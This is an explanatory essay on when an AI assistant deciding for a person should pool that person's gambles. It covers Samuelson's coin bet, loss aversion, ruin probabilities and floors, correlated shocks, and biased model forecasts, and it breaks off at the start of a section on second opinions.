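# When a person's gambles should not be pooled: correlated losses, ruin and compounding

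## Why an assistant would pool a person's gambles

A person who faces a risky choice can judge it on its own or together with the other risks they will face, and the two methods often give opposite answers. The difference matters to anyone who builds or checks an AI assistant with authority to choose for someone, because such an assistant may settle hundreds of small risks a year and can easily add them up. Economists have studied the problem largely through a bet that Paul Samuelson, himself an economist, described in *Risk and Uncertainty* in 1963. Over lunch, he had offered some colleagues the chance to call a coin toss, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if they were wrong. One colleague declined because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets.

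### One bet and a hundred

The colleague's reason is loss aversion, which means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, with both measured from a reference point such as present wealth. *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1993) models his preferences with a simple scale on which each dollar lost counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar gained. On that scale one bet is worth half of 200 minus half of 250, or minus $25, although its average payout is plus $50. The weight of 2.5 is only an illustration, but it is close to experimental findings. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated 2.25. In another experiment, half of a group of Cornell students received coffee mugs, and the median owner asked for roughly 2.5 times what the median non-owner would pay.

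Now suppose the same man considers two bets together. He wins $400 one time in four, wins $100 half the time and loses $200 one time in four. On the same scale, the pair is worth 100 plus 50 minus 125, or plus $25. He dislikes losses as much as before, but half the time a win now offsets a loss before he counts it. Judging each risky choice apart from the person's other risks is called narrow bracketing, and judging many together by the distribution of their combined outcome is called broad bracketing, or pooling. In Benartzi and Thaler's account, the colleague accepts two or more bets as long as he does not have to watch them play out. If he watches and scores every toss separately, each one is again worth minus $25 to him.

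The contrast is much larger with a hundred bets, which have a mean of $5,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the mean, is $150 for one bet. It grows with the square root of the number of independent bets, so it is $1,500 for a hundred. The colleague loses money only if he wins 33 tosses or fewer. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, gives the chance of any loss as 1 in 2,300, and the chance of losing more than $1,000 as 1 in 62,000. The extra weight on losses therefore takes only about 23 cents off the value of the hundred bets when they are scored together, whereas scoring them one at a time gives a total of minus $2,500.

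This makes pooling attractive to the designer of an assistant. Rabin observes that people might refuse one such bet on each of a hundred days and yet accept all hundred if offered them together. A person who does so gives up $5,000 on average to avoid a tiny overall risk. An assistant that keeps a full list of a year's choices can consider them together and avoid this mistake, if it is one. That doesn't settle whether the designer may let the assistant's arithmetic replace the person's own feeling about losses.

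In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson gives an everyday version of the coin bet: whether to buy a laptop warranty. Shops generally expect to make money on warranties, so a buyer who goes without one takes a favourable bet. He conjectures that most people would skip the warranty if they were buying a hundred laptops, provided that one breakdown didn't make others more likely.

As an invented example, suppose a warranty costs $60, one laptop in twenty fails, and a failure costs $800. Compared with buying the warranty, going without saves $60 in nineteen cases out of twenty and costs $740 in the other. The average is a gain of $20, but on the 2.5 scale the choice is worth minus $35.50, so a loss-averse buyer pays for the cover. A hundred such choices have a mean gain of $2,000 and are worth about $1,800 on the same scale. Pooling still makes sense, but the chance of an overall loss is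 now about 13 per cent, since five failures are expected and eight are enough to cause a loss. The coin's low chance of an overall loss does not carry over to choices with a rare, large loss, even when the choices are fully independent, so an assistant has to work out the distribution for the choices it actually faces.

Benartzi and Thaler suspect that narrow bracketing costs people far more than the price of a few warranties. Since 1926 American stocks had returned about 7 per cent a year after inflation, and treasury bills less than 1 per cent. Ordinary caution about wealth would explain that gap only if it were implausibly strong. In Benartzi and Thaler's simulations, an investor with Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion who checked the portfolio about once a year would be indifferent between stocks and bonds, even when saving for a retirement decades away. This result makes narrow bracketing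 a plausible cause of the gap, but it does not establish that investors reason this way, and the two acknowledge that no test could single out one explanation as correct.

### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson thought his colleague had made an error. Samuelson judged choices by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good each outcome is for the person, and the colleague had assured him that he too accepted it as the right basis for choice. In this theory, utility usually depends on a person's total wealth, whereas under loss aversion it depends on changes from a reference point. An extra dollar normally adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one, and this alone makes people cautious about large risks.

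By that standard, a high chance of coming out ahead is not enough to justify a bet. Samuelson examined a rule that always picks whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Under this rule, you would take the hundred bets. You would also take a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million with probability 0.49, which few people could or would accept. The rule can also rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. A designer who treats a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing as enough reason to bet has built this rule into the assistant.

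Samuelson proved that if a person who maximises expected utility would refuse a bet at every wealth level that a series of such bets could reach, they must also refuse the series, however long it is. The theorem assumes that the bets are independent.

The proof is easiest to follow backwards from the last toss. After 99 tosses, Stefánsson calculates, the colleague's wealth is between $9,900 below and $19,800 above its starting level. By assumption he would refuse the bet anywhere in that range, so the hundredth toss lowers his expected utility whatever the first 99 brought. He should therefore prefer 99 bets to 100, and by the same reasoning 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Working backwards also avoids an objection that the philosopher Lara Buchak raised to Samuelson's own sketch, which began with the first toss. She argued that a person who knows that more bets are coming may sensibly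 accept a first one that he would refuse alone.

Exponential utility, −e^(−ax), illustrates the result. Here x is the change in wealth, and a measures caution and is the same at every wealth level. One coin bet multiplies expected utility, which is negative, by m = ½(e^(−200a) + e^(100a)). A hundred independent bets multiply it by m to the hundredth power. If m is above 1, the single bet lowers expected utility and the hundred bets lower it further. This happens when a is above about 0.0048 per dollar.

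That number also shows how strange such a person would be. At the turning point, he would value an extra dollar roughly 800 billion billion times as much if he were $10,000 poorer. Rabin arrives at the same figure for the colleague and concludes that diminishing utility of wealth cannot be why people refuse bets of this size. He accepts that the theorem is mathematically correct but calls its advice about the hundred bets "crazy", because the premise behind it describes almost nobody.

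The argument therefore depends mainly on the wealth-range condition. A person must refuse the bet today, and also after losing almost $10,000 and after gaining almost $20,000. Samuelson himself added in a footnote that if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher incomes, and losses at lower incomes do not become infinitely bad, a long series may well be the best choice for someone who refuses one bet.

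The loss-averse colleague fails the condition too, at least if his reference point stays where it was at lunch. If he is $200 ahead, a further bet would leave him either $400 or $100 ahead. That is worth $250 on average, against the $200 he already has, so he accepts. If losses count 2.5 times as much as gains, he refuses only while his wealth is within about $33 of the reference point. If his reference point instead moves to his new wealth after every toss, he refuses each bet as it comes, but he no longer maximises the expected utility of wealth, so the theorem does not apply to him.

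Stefánsson instead challenges the dominance principle that the backward argument needs: if you would rather not add a bet to any of the results that a package could produce, you should rather not add it to the package. A person who cares about the spread of the total may value a second bet because it can offset the first, and checking the results one at a time leaves out that benefit. In his view, the argument begs the question against anyone who thinks that risk aversion can be rational in itself. An assistant's designer can therefore consistently find the hundred bets attractive, but only by giving up either the wealth-range premise or strict expected utility.

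### When a longer series becomes acceptable

People who accept expected utility theory disagree about how common the exceptions are. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with the theory and "quite usual". Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, summarises two of Ross's results. The first is that only linear and exponential utility functions reject the same gambles at every wealth level, so the condition behind Samuelson's theorem is narrow. The second is that a class of other functions has what Ross called the eventual acceptance property, which means that a person with such a function may refuse one good bet, or ten, but will accept a long enough series.

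In Hammarlid's account, the chance of an overall loss shrinks exponentially as the number of bets grows, while the largest possible loss keeps growing. If the person's utility falls slowly enough as losses deepen, the shrinking chance outweighs the growing loss, and some finite number of bets becomes acceptable. For the coin bet, his condition gives the same critical rate as before, 0.0048 per dollar. If the badness of a loss doubled with every further $150, a long enough series would still be worth taking, but if it doubled with every further $100, his condition would no longer guarantee this.

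Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for people who accept a given dollar risk more readily as they grow richer. Most economists assume that people have this trait, called decreasing absolute risk aversion, and much evidence supports the assumption. Whelan proves that the wealth threshold above which such people accept N independent favourable bets rises with N, so someone too poor to accept one bet is also too poor to accept two or ten.

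The proof covers only bets small enough for a second-order approximation of utility. A person is then indifferent to taking N bets when their absolute risk aversion equals 2μ/(σ² + Nμ²), where μ is the mean and σ² the variance of one bet. This fraction falls as N rises, because the gain from the mean grows in proportion to N, while the penalty for risk includes a term that grows with N squared. The person therefore has to be less risk-averse, and hence richer, to accept more bets.

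For larger bets, Whelan relies on computed examples and rules out any series that could push wealth below zero. He uses utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, a number that measures caution about risks taken as a share of wealth. At a value of 2, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. Only people with more than $10,000 can be offered the hundred bets. At wealth of $10,001, refusing the hundred bets requires relative risk aversion above 8.5, and refusing a single bet requires a value above 48, both far beyond usual estimates. No single value can therefore explain why the colleague refused one bet but was willing to take a hundred. Whelan infers that refusing one bet is harder to reconcile with expected utility than accepting the hundred, and that loss aversion most likely explains the refusal.

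Ross and Whelan do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about utility at very low wealth. The eventual acceptance result requires utility to fall at a bounded rate even when losses run far into debt. In Whelan's main examples, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, and wealth cannot go below zero. An assistant therefore learns little from the length of a series of gambles until it knows how bad the worst run of losses would be for the person.

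Both results also assume that the person must play the whole series. Samuelson specified that his colleague could not drop out partway and would learn the result only after all hundred tosses. An assistant can often stop partway. Whelan cites the economist Christian Gollier, who showed in 1996 that people with decreasing absolute risk aversion will accept bets in a series they may leave, even when they would refuse the same bets alone. The more rounds remain, the less wealth they need to be willing to start.

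For example, a person with $390 and relative risk aversion of 2 is just under the threshold for a single bet.

| Offer | Certain wealth that is equally good |
|---|---|
| No bet | $390 |
| One bet | $389 |
| Two bets, both compulsory | $377 |
| Two bets, with a stop after a first loss | $392 |
| Two bets, with a stop after a first win | $374 |

Only the offer that lets the person stop after a loss is better than not betting. A win lifts him to $590, where the next bet is worth taking, and a loss drops him to $290, where it is not. Stopping after a win would have him bet again at $290 but not at $590, which is worse than having no choice at all. The option to stop has no value to someone who fully meets Samuelson's condition, since that person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Whelan also notes that the option is a poor defence of the colleague's appeal to the law of large numbers,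 because a series that ends early may never become large.

### Adding risks and subdividing them

Samuelson traced the colleague's confidence to the common but mistaken belief that an insurer becomes safer by covering more ships. An insurer that doubles its ships also doubles the most it can lose. Each owner of the company is safer when more owners share the same pool. If every owner sells half of his shares to a newcomer, each has less at risk even though the number of ships has not changed. Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets at a hundredth of the size, $2 against $1.

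| Offer | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of overall loss | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 | 1 in 2 | −$100 |
| A hundred bets, $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 1 in 2,300 | −$10,000 |
| A hundred bets, $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 | 1 in 2,300 | −$100 |

The hundred small bets have the same mean as the single bet and a tenth of its standard deviation, and their worst result is no worse. Almost any utility curve is close to a straight line over such a narrow range of wealth, which is why Samuelson said that an expected-utility maximiser will accept favourable odds if the bets are small enough. The hundred full-sized bets have the same low chance of loss as the small ones, but their standard deviation is ten times that of the single bet and their worst result is a hundred times as bad.

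An assistant that accepts a hundred of a person's favourable choices at full size is adding risks, and that person bears all the losses. To subdivide the risks, the assistant would have to lower the stake on each choice or find other people to share it. Many household decisions allow neither; a buyer, for example, must accept or decline a warranty as a whole. The appeal of the package then depends on how unlikely a bad total is, and for the hundred coin bets that probability rests on three assumptions.

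The bets must be independent. If a single cause decided all hundred tosses, the mean would still be $5,000, but the person would have a one-in-two chance of losing $10,000. The person must also be able to survive any run of losses before the last toss, because ruin partway through removes later wins that the average includes. And the stakes must stay fixed at $100 a toss, so that the results add up. When each stake is a share of current wealth, gains and losses compound, and a bet with a favourable average can still shrink the wealth of a person who keeps taking it.

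## Finding the losses that would end the series

To test whether a person can survive every run of losses, an assistant has to find out how much they can lose before the series ends, and how likely their losses are to reach that amount at any point.

### Setting the floor

A person's floor is the level of money, health or standing below which they suffer lasting harm or can no longer take the later bets. Ruin means reaching the floor or falling below it. For money, the floor is usually well above zero. Someone with $3,000 in the bank who must pay $2,500 in rent and loan instalments before the next payday has only $500 to lose. Owning a house or a pension doesn't change that figure unless they can turn it into cash before the payments are due. An overdraft raises the figure for as long as the bank keeps the overdraft open, but using it costs money.

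When a person borrows to invest, a smaller fall in price can end the series. Suppose a person buys $10,000 of shares with $5,000 of their own money and $5,000 from a broker, who requires the person's own stake to stay above 30 per cent of the shares' value. Once the shares fall to about $7,140, a drop of 29 per cent, the broker demands more cash (a margin call) and sells the shares if the person can't pay. After the sale, the person has about $2,140 left and doesn't benefit if the price recovers a month later. A forecast of the year-end price would miss this risk, because a forced sale depends on how low the price falls during the year.

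Some floors can't be measured in money. An insurer may refuse to renew a household's policy after several claims, even small ones. A driver with nine penalty points who loses their licence at twelve is one three-point offence away from that floor, however much money they have. An injury can end a career in manual work, and death ends every series. An assistant has to track these floors separately, since spare cash can't make up for a lost licence. One choice may also bring the person closer to several floors at once. For example, putting off a brake repair saves money this month but risks a fine, a lost licence and a crash.

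A person who falls to a floor can sometimes recover. In mathematics, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave, such as death. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) reserves the word ruin for unrecoverable losses. It was written by several researchers including Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks. The paper notes that a gambler who loses everything may still be able to work and earn a new stake. It also suggests measuring a harm by adding up its severity over the whole time it lasts. If being without a driving licence costs someone $700 a month in lost work, a six-month ban costs $4,200, while a permanent ban with twenty years of work ahead costs $168,000. An assistant that records both as "licence lost", without the duration, will badly misjudge one of them.

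### The chance of reaching it

For Samuelson's coin bet, the chance of ruin has a short derivation. Count money in units of $100, so that a win brings two units and a loss costs one, and let z be the chance that a person who keeps betting ever falls one unit below where they are now. Half the time they lose the first toss and have already fallen one unit. Otherwise they are two units up and have to fall three units to get there. No toss loses more than one unit, so they must pass down through each level in turn, and each of those three steps again has chance z. Therefore:

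z = (1 + z³)/2

One solution, z = 1, means certain ruin and applies to bets that are not favourable on average. The coin bet is favourable, so the right solution is the one between 0 and 1, about 0.618. The chance of ever losing k units is then z to the power k. *Gambler's ruin probability* (Katriel, 2012) proves a general formula that covers games with larger losses. Under that formula, the chance of ruin also shrinks exponentially as the starting money grows.

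The table applies the result to three people who accept the hundred bets and have to stop if they reach the floor. The last column shows how much harm being at the floor would have to cause, beyond the money lost, to cancel the average gain for someone who otherwise cares only about the average.

| Money above the floor | Chance of ruin | Average result | Extra harm that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
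| $500 | 9.0% | $4,600 | $51,000 |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | $4,970 | $610,000 |
| $2,000 | under 0.01% | $5,000 | $77 million |

The formula gives the chance of ruin over endless play, but nearly all of that risk comes in the first hundred tosses, before the winnings have built up. For the person with $500, more than half of it comes in the first eight tosses.

The hundred bets had about a 0.04 per cent chance of ending in a net loss. The chance that the person with $500 hits the floor is roughly two hundred times as high. More than 99 per cent of the runs that hit it would have ended in profit if the person could have borrowed enough to keep playing. An assistant that simulates only the final balance would count almost all of these runs as successes.

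Whether the person with $500 should accept depends on what happens at the floor. The forced stops lower the average by only about $400, because the runs that never hit the floor do so well. The series is still a good offer if hitting the floor means a month without restaurants, but the person should refuse if it means eviction and they would pay more than $51,000 to avoid that. With another $500 of savings, that threshold would be twelve times as high.

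Being able to replace lost money protects a person as much as savings do. If the person with $500 can replace it once from next month's pay, and the remaining bets can wait until then, they have to lose five units twice before they must stop for good. The chance of that is 0.618 to the tenth power, or 0.8 per cent, the same as if they had started with $1,000.

These chances are low partly because the coin bet is so favourable. Katriel describes a game that costs three units to play and pays a random prize averaging 3.01 units. The game is favourable too, but a player who starts with 100 units has a 52 per cent chance of eventual ruin, and one who starts with 500 still has a 3.6 per cent chance. An assistant that pools many choices with a small average gain needs a much larger reserve than it would for the coin bet.

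A single flip of the coin also never costs more than $100. But suppose a freelancer with $500 to spare needs a laptop for work and goes without the $60 warranty. One laptop in twenty fails, and the $800 bill would immediately put them below the floor. Going without the warranty saves money on average, but that doesn't make this outcome less likely. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb credits the Swedish actuary Harald Cramér with showing that insurance cannot work if a single shock could ruin the insurer. An assistant should first compare the largest single loss with the amount the person has above the floor, and only then calculate anything else.

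No reserve brings the chance of ruin to exactly zero. Samuelson observed that casino managers set the odds in their own favour and can make ruin very unlikely, but can never be sure that a run of bad luck won't bankrupt the casino. He also described a person at bare subsistence, for whom any loss is almost infinitely bad. That person might refuse every series that could involve a loss, however small the chance.

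### Small risks that repeat

With the coin, each win moves the person further from the floor, so someone with $1,000 can play for ever and still have a 99.2 per cent chance of never reaching it. Many other risks do not fall with each success. A motorcyclist's next ride is about as dangerous as the last, however many have gone well. If each exposure carries the same chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent, this is 10 per cent after ten exposures, passes 50 per cent after 69 and reaches 95 per cent after 300. When p is 1 in 10,000, it passes 50 per cent after about 6,900 exposures, or nineteen years at one a day.

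A person can learn little about a risk of this kind from a clean record. If the risk is 1 per cent per exposure, half of all people would get through 68 or 69 exposures unharmed, and a clean record would become surprising only after about 300. *The Precautionary Principle* compares relying on past survival to calling Russian roulette safe because the last round killed nobody.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which repeating a risk changes which choice is better. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery, minus one point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip, compared with 80 for the safe route.

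The figure of 89 applies only if the robot still exists at the start of the trip. A robot that always takes the direct route completes trip n with probability 0.99ⁿ, so its expected total after n trips is 90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ), which equals 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| Trips | Expected total, direct route | Expected total, safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 852 | 800 |
| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 |
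| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 |

From the 23rd trip on, the safe route has the higher expected total. The direct route's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, however long the robot stays in service, while the safe route's total grows without limit.

Baumann and colleagues use the robot to introduce non-ergodic rewards, whose average for one robot over time differs from the average over many robots. They warn that short-term averages can mislead. In this example, multiplying 89 by the number of trips gives the wrong answer, while the expected total for the whole series is correct because it accounts for the trips lost when the robot is destroyed.

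A full evaluation also shows when the crowd is worth the risk. The direct route gains 9.1 points on the current trip but gives up 1 per cent of everything the robot would earn afterwards, so it is worth taking only when the later trips are worth less than 910 points. A robot with a fixed number of trips to make should therefore take the safe route until eleven trips remain, then the direct route. People can reason about their own risks in the same way. The loss from ruin includes the value of the future it cuts off, so it is largest when most of that future is still ahead.

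For the same reason, an assistant must not count ruin twice. The average of $4,600 for the person with $500 already leaves out the bets they never get to play, so the assistant should subtract only the further harm of being at the floor, such as the eviction. Adding up a hundred bets at $50 each would be wrong, because the person may not get to play them all.

The calculation also has to use the person's own risk and floor. Baumann and colleagues imagine that the robot might work in either a small town or a big city, and warn that a policy based on the average of the two may suit neither. Suppose the chance of destruction is 0.1 per cent a trip in the town and 1.9 per cent in the city. The average is still 1 per cent, which favours the safe route over a hundred trips, but in the town the direct route would earn about 560 points more. An assistant that uses a typical customer's savings as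 everyone's reserve makes the same mistake, which is dangerous for customers who have less.

### Whether to rule out ruin altogether

In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb and his colleagues make the stronger claim that risks of ruin do not belong in cost-benefit analysis at all. They argue that a harm that lasts forever is infinite, and is still infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero, so no finite gain can balance it. They also argue that anyone who accepts a small risk of ruin once has just as much reason to accept the next, and that over enough repetitions ruin becomes certain. They conclude that one must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

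The argument from repetition works only if the risk does not shrink and the series does not end. It does not apply to the coin bet, where the risk shrinks as the winnings grow, or to a human life, which ends. A one-in-a-million risk of death every day for fifty years adds up to 1.8 per cent, which is worth knowing about but far from certainty. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb applies the argument to individuals and says that a person who rides a motorcycle a lot will reduce their life expectancy. That is true, but the loss is finite, and a rider can weigh it against what riding is worth to them.

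Critics of the claim about infinite harm reply that everyone accepts some small risk of death, for instance by crossing the road. *The Precautionary Principle* answers that people look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to anyone else. Taleb and his colleagues intend their rule for harm that could spread through a whole society or end all life, and they leave individuals to decide whether to "bet the farm". This answer defends the rule as public policy, but it also means the rule doesn't cover most of what a personal assistant decides.

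The rule would in any case give no guidance when applied to one person, because even staying in bed carries some chance of death. If death counts as an infinite loss, then staying in bed, crossing at the lights and running across a motorway all have the same infinite expected loss, and the assistant cannot rank them.

In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) explore the more modest position that a person may reasonably refuse to take any risk of disaster for a small gain. They grant that people cross busy streets to hunt for a bargain and drive without a seat belt, but they don't think this shows that refusing such risks is unreasonable. A more challenging objection, in their view, is that a person who keeps refusing tiny risks may give up large gains in the long run, even though the combined risk might still have been very small. They suggest in reply that a single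 refusal can be reasonable even when a general policy of refusing would not be.

That reply does not help an assistant, because an assistant that handles hundreds of similar choices is carrying out a policy. Suppose it turns down 300 choices a year, each of which would save $5 at a one-in-ten-million risk of death. The person gives up $1,500 a year to avoid about a 1 in 33,000 yearly risk of death. Some people would pay that much and others would not, but nobody can judge the trade from one $5 choice.

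Anyone who treats ruin as infinitely bad must say where it begins. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss the philosopher Larry Temkin's sequence of incomes, which falls from over a million dollars a year to nothing, one dollar at a time. At each step, it seems reasonable to risk losing a dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one. Suppose that is right at every step, that "equally good" carries over from one comparison to the next, and that replacing a prize in a gamble with an equally good one never changes the gamble's value. Then the second-highest income is exactly as good as some gamble that could leave the person with nothing and could gain them at most one dollar.

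One way out is to say that the value drops by an infinite amount somewhere in the sequence, but it is hard to say which dollar would make that difference. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that the principle about small steps is at fault. For an assistant, the puzzle is a reason to derive the floor from real obligations, such as the rent or the broker's 30 per cent, where one dollar can change what happens next. Even there the drop is finite, since most people would accept some tiny chance of eviction in return for a large enough benefit.

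For floors of this kind, the person can limit the total chance of reaching them. Suppose someone accepts a 1 per cent chance of hitting the cash floor within a year, and the assistant expects 300 choices that could each cause this. Each choice can then carry a chance of about 1 in 30,000. If the assistant instead applied the 1 per cent limit to each choice separately, the person could have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the floor by the end of the year. Both calculations treat the 300 risks as independent.

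## Testing whether the losses can arrive together

A yearly limit on ruin can be split equally among 300 choices even if the choices are not independent. If each has a 1 in 30,000 chance of taking the person to the floor by itself, the total chance cannot exceed 1 per cent, and any overlap lowers it. But this calculation covers only losses large enough to reach the floor alone. Most of the risks an assistant pools are smaller, and they endanger the person only when many go wrong together. That was extremely unlikely for the hundred coin bets because they were independent.

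### What correlation does to the spread

Correlation measures how closely two results move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Independent bets have a correlation of 0. Suppose that each of n bets has variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the total then consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For Samuelson's hundred bets with ρ = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 10.9, and the standard deviation of the total rises from $1,500 to about $4,950. The mean is still $5,000, so breaking even is about one standard deviation below the mean instead of more than three.

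Dividing n by the same factor gives the effective number of bets, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. This is the number of independent bets that would spread risk equally well.

| Pairwise correlation | 10 bets | 100 bets | 1,000 bets | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of independent bets never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between bets. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred bets spread risk about as well as nine independent ones, and adding another nine hundred raises the effective number by less than one. The right stake on each bet gets smaller as the correlation rises.

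Negative correlation would help, but a large set of bets can't have much of it. Because a variance cannot be negative, the average correlation between pairs in a set of a hundred bets cannot be lower than −1/99, or about −0.01. An assistant may find something that offsets one large risk, but it cannot make a hundred choices all offset one another.

### Why a correlation figure is not enough

A common shock is a single event or error that makes many bets lose together. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a shock that cuts the chance of winning each of Samuelson's bets to 10 per cent. To keep the overall chance of winning each bet at 50 per cent, the chance without a shock must be about 52.1 per cent. Dividing the variance of this shifting chance (0.0084) by the variance of a single fair toss (0.25) gives a pairwise correlation of about 0.034, which is low enough that most people would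 dismiss it.

If the shock comes, however, the person can expect to win about ten bets and lose ninety, for a loss of around $7,000. The total has a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of about $3,120. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 0.006 per cent chance of losing $7,000 or more, but the true chance is 2.9 per cent, nearly 500 times as high. The same curve gives a 5.5 per cent chance of any overall loss, close to the true 5.0 per cent, so a designer who checked only that figure would think the approximation worked.

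A different shared cause can produce the same correlation with almost no risk of disaster. In the second row below, the chance of winning each gamble is either 41 or 59 per cent, with equal probability, and stays the same for the whole series.

| What the bets share | Correlation | Standard deviation | Chance of overall loss | Chance of losing $7,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $1,500 | 0.04% | practically zero |
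| A chance of winning of 41% or 59% | 0.034 | $3,120 | about 3% | practically zero |
| A 5% risk of a severe shock | 0.034 | $3,120 | 5% | 2.9% |

In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann describe correlation as a natural measure of dependence for risks that follow a joint normal distribution or one of its close relatives, the elliptical distributions. For other risks, they argue, a risk manager has to know more than the correlation about how the risks depend on each other. The last two rows of the table have the same average result and variance for each bet and the same correlations, so an assistant that stores only those figures cannot tell the two rows apart.

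The shock also changes how much savings protect a person. The next table repeats the earlier ruin calculation for people who must stop if they reach the floor.

| Money above the floor | Chance of ruin, independent bets | Chance of ruin, with the 5% shock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| $2,000 | under 0.01% | 5.0% |

If the shock can happen, raising the reserve from $1,000 to $2,000 barely lowers the chance of ruin, because a $7,000 shock exhausts either reserve. The person would need about $8,000 above the floor to bring that chance below 1 per cent.

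A record without a shock can also make the bets look better than they are. If each hundred bets took a year, a person would have a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without a shock. Someone who did would average about $5,630 a year, more than the true mean of $5,000.

### Where one person's shocks come from

Someone's job, home and savings often depend on the same employer or region. A person might work at the only large factory in a town, own a house nearby and hold shares in the company. If the factory closes, their pay stops, the shares fall, and the house loses value because their neighbours are trying to sell at the same time. In the United States, they may also lose their health insurance. An assistant that looked at the job, the house and the shares separately could find each reasonable.

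Illness can have a similar effect. It cuts earnings and brings bills, and it can also stop a person from doing things the assistant assumed they could do when it judged other choices. They may miss the deadline for returning a faulty purchase, or have to pay a mechanic for a repair they had planned to do themselves.

In a recession, employers cut jobs while share prices fall. Banks may also withdraw an overdraft that the assistant had counted as part of the reserve, and relatives who would normally lend money may be short of it themselves. The person then has larger losses and less money above the floor to meet them.

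Flood insurance shows how weak correlations between counties can produce strong correlations between groups of counties. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010), in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, compared yearly flood claims in American counties, adjusted for local income. The claims of two randomly chosen counties had an average correlation of 0.04, and 91 per cent of the pairwise correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the average correlation between the combined claims of two random groups of counties was 0.23 for groups of a hundred and 0.71 for groups of five hundred. For crop losses, the correlation rose faster, from 0.13 for single counties to 0.88 for groups of a hundred.

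If all bets are the same size and any two have correlation ρ, the total results of two separate groups of n bets have correlation nρ/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Two groups of a hundred coin bets that share the 5 per cent shock therefore have a correlation of 0.78, although the correlation between any two single bets is only 0.034. County flood losses vary greatly in size, which is probably why their correlation grew more slowly than this formula implies. Dividing a person's choices between two accounts or two assistants gives little protection if the same shock can reach both.

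### The assistant's own error

The assistant itself can be the common cause. If it underestimates how often appliances break, it will be too optimistic each time it declines a warranty, even if the appliances fail independently.

Suppose its estimate of the edge, the average gain per bet, is uncertain with standard deviation τ, and the same error affects all n bets. Luck adds nσ² to the variance of the total, as before. The error adds up across the bets instead of cancelling, so it contributes (nτ)², and the variance becomes:

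nσ² + n²τ²

For the coin bet, an error of 10 percentage points in the chance of winning changes the edge by $30. If τ is $30, the error matters as much as luck at 25 bets and more beyond that. At a hundred bets, the standard deviation is about $3,350 and the chance of an overall loss is about 7 per cent, compared with 0.04 per cent when the edge is known. At a thousand bets, the chance is still 5 per cent. More bets cannot bring it below 4.8 per cent, the chance that the true edge is negative if the error follows a normal curve.

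Only better evidence about the edge reduces τ, and the results of the bets can provide some. A hundred independent results measure the edge to within about $15, so an assistant that starts with a small batch and compares the results with its forecast can discover a large mistake before repeating it a thousand times.

Language models do make errors that lean in one direction. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. If "yes" meant winning the coin bet, an assistant with the same bias would overstate the $50 edge by $21 to $42 a bet. If "yes" meant that a laptop would break, it would buy too many warranties.

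Spiro also reports that the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure overstates how far the models share mistakes, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. If half the questions resolved "yes" and two forecasters made unrelated forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. The models' shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence that switching models may leave the error in place.

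### How much a second opinion helps

A designer might try to reduce the error by asking the same model several times or asking several models. Researchers have measured how much independent information the extra answers add, mostly with the effective-number formula above.

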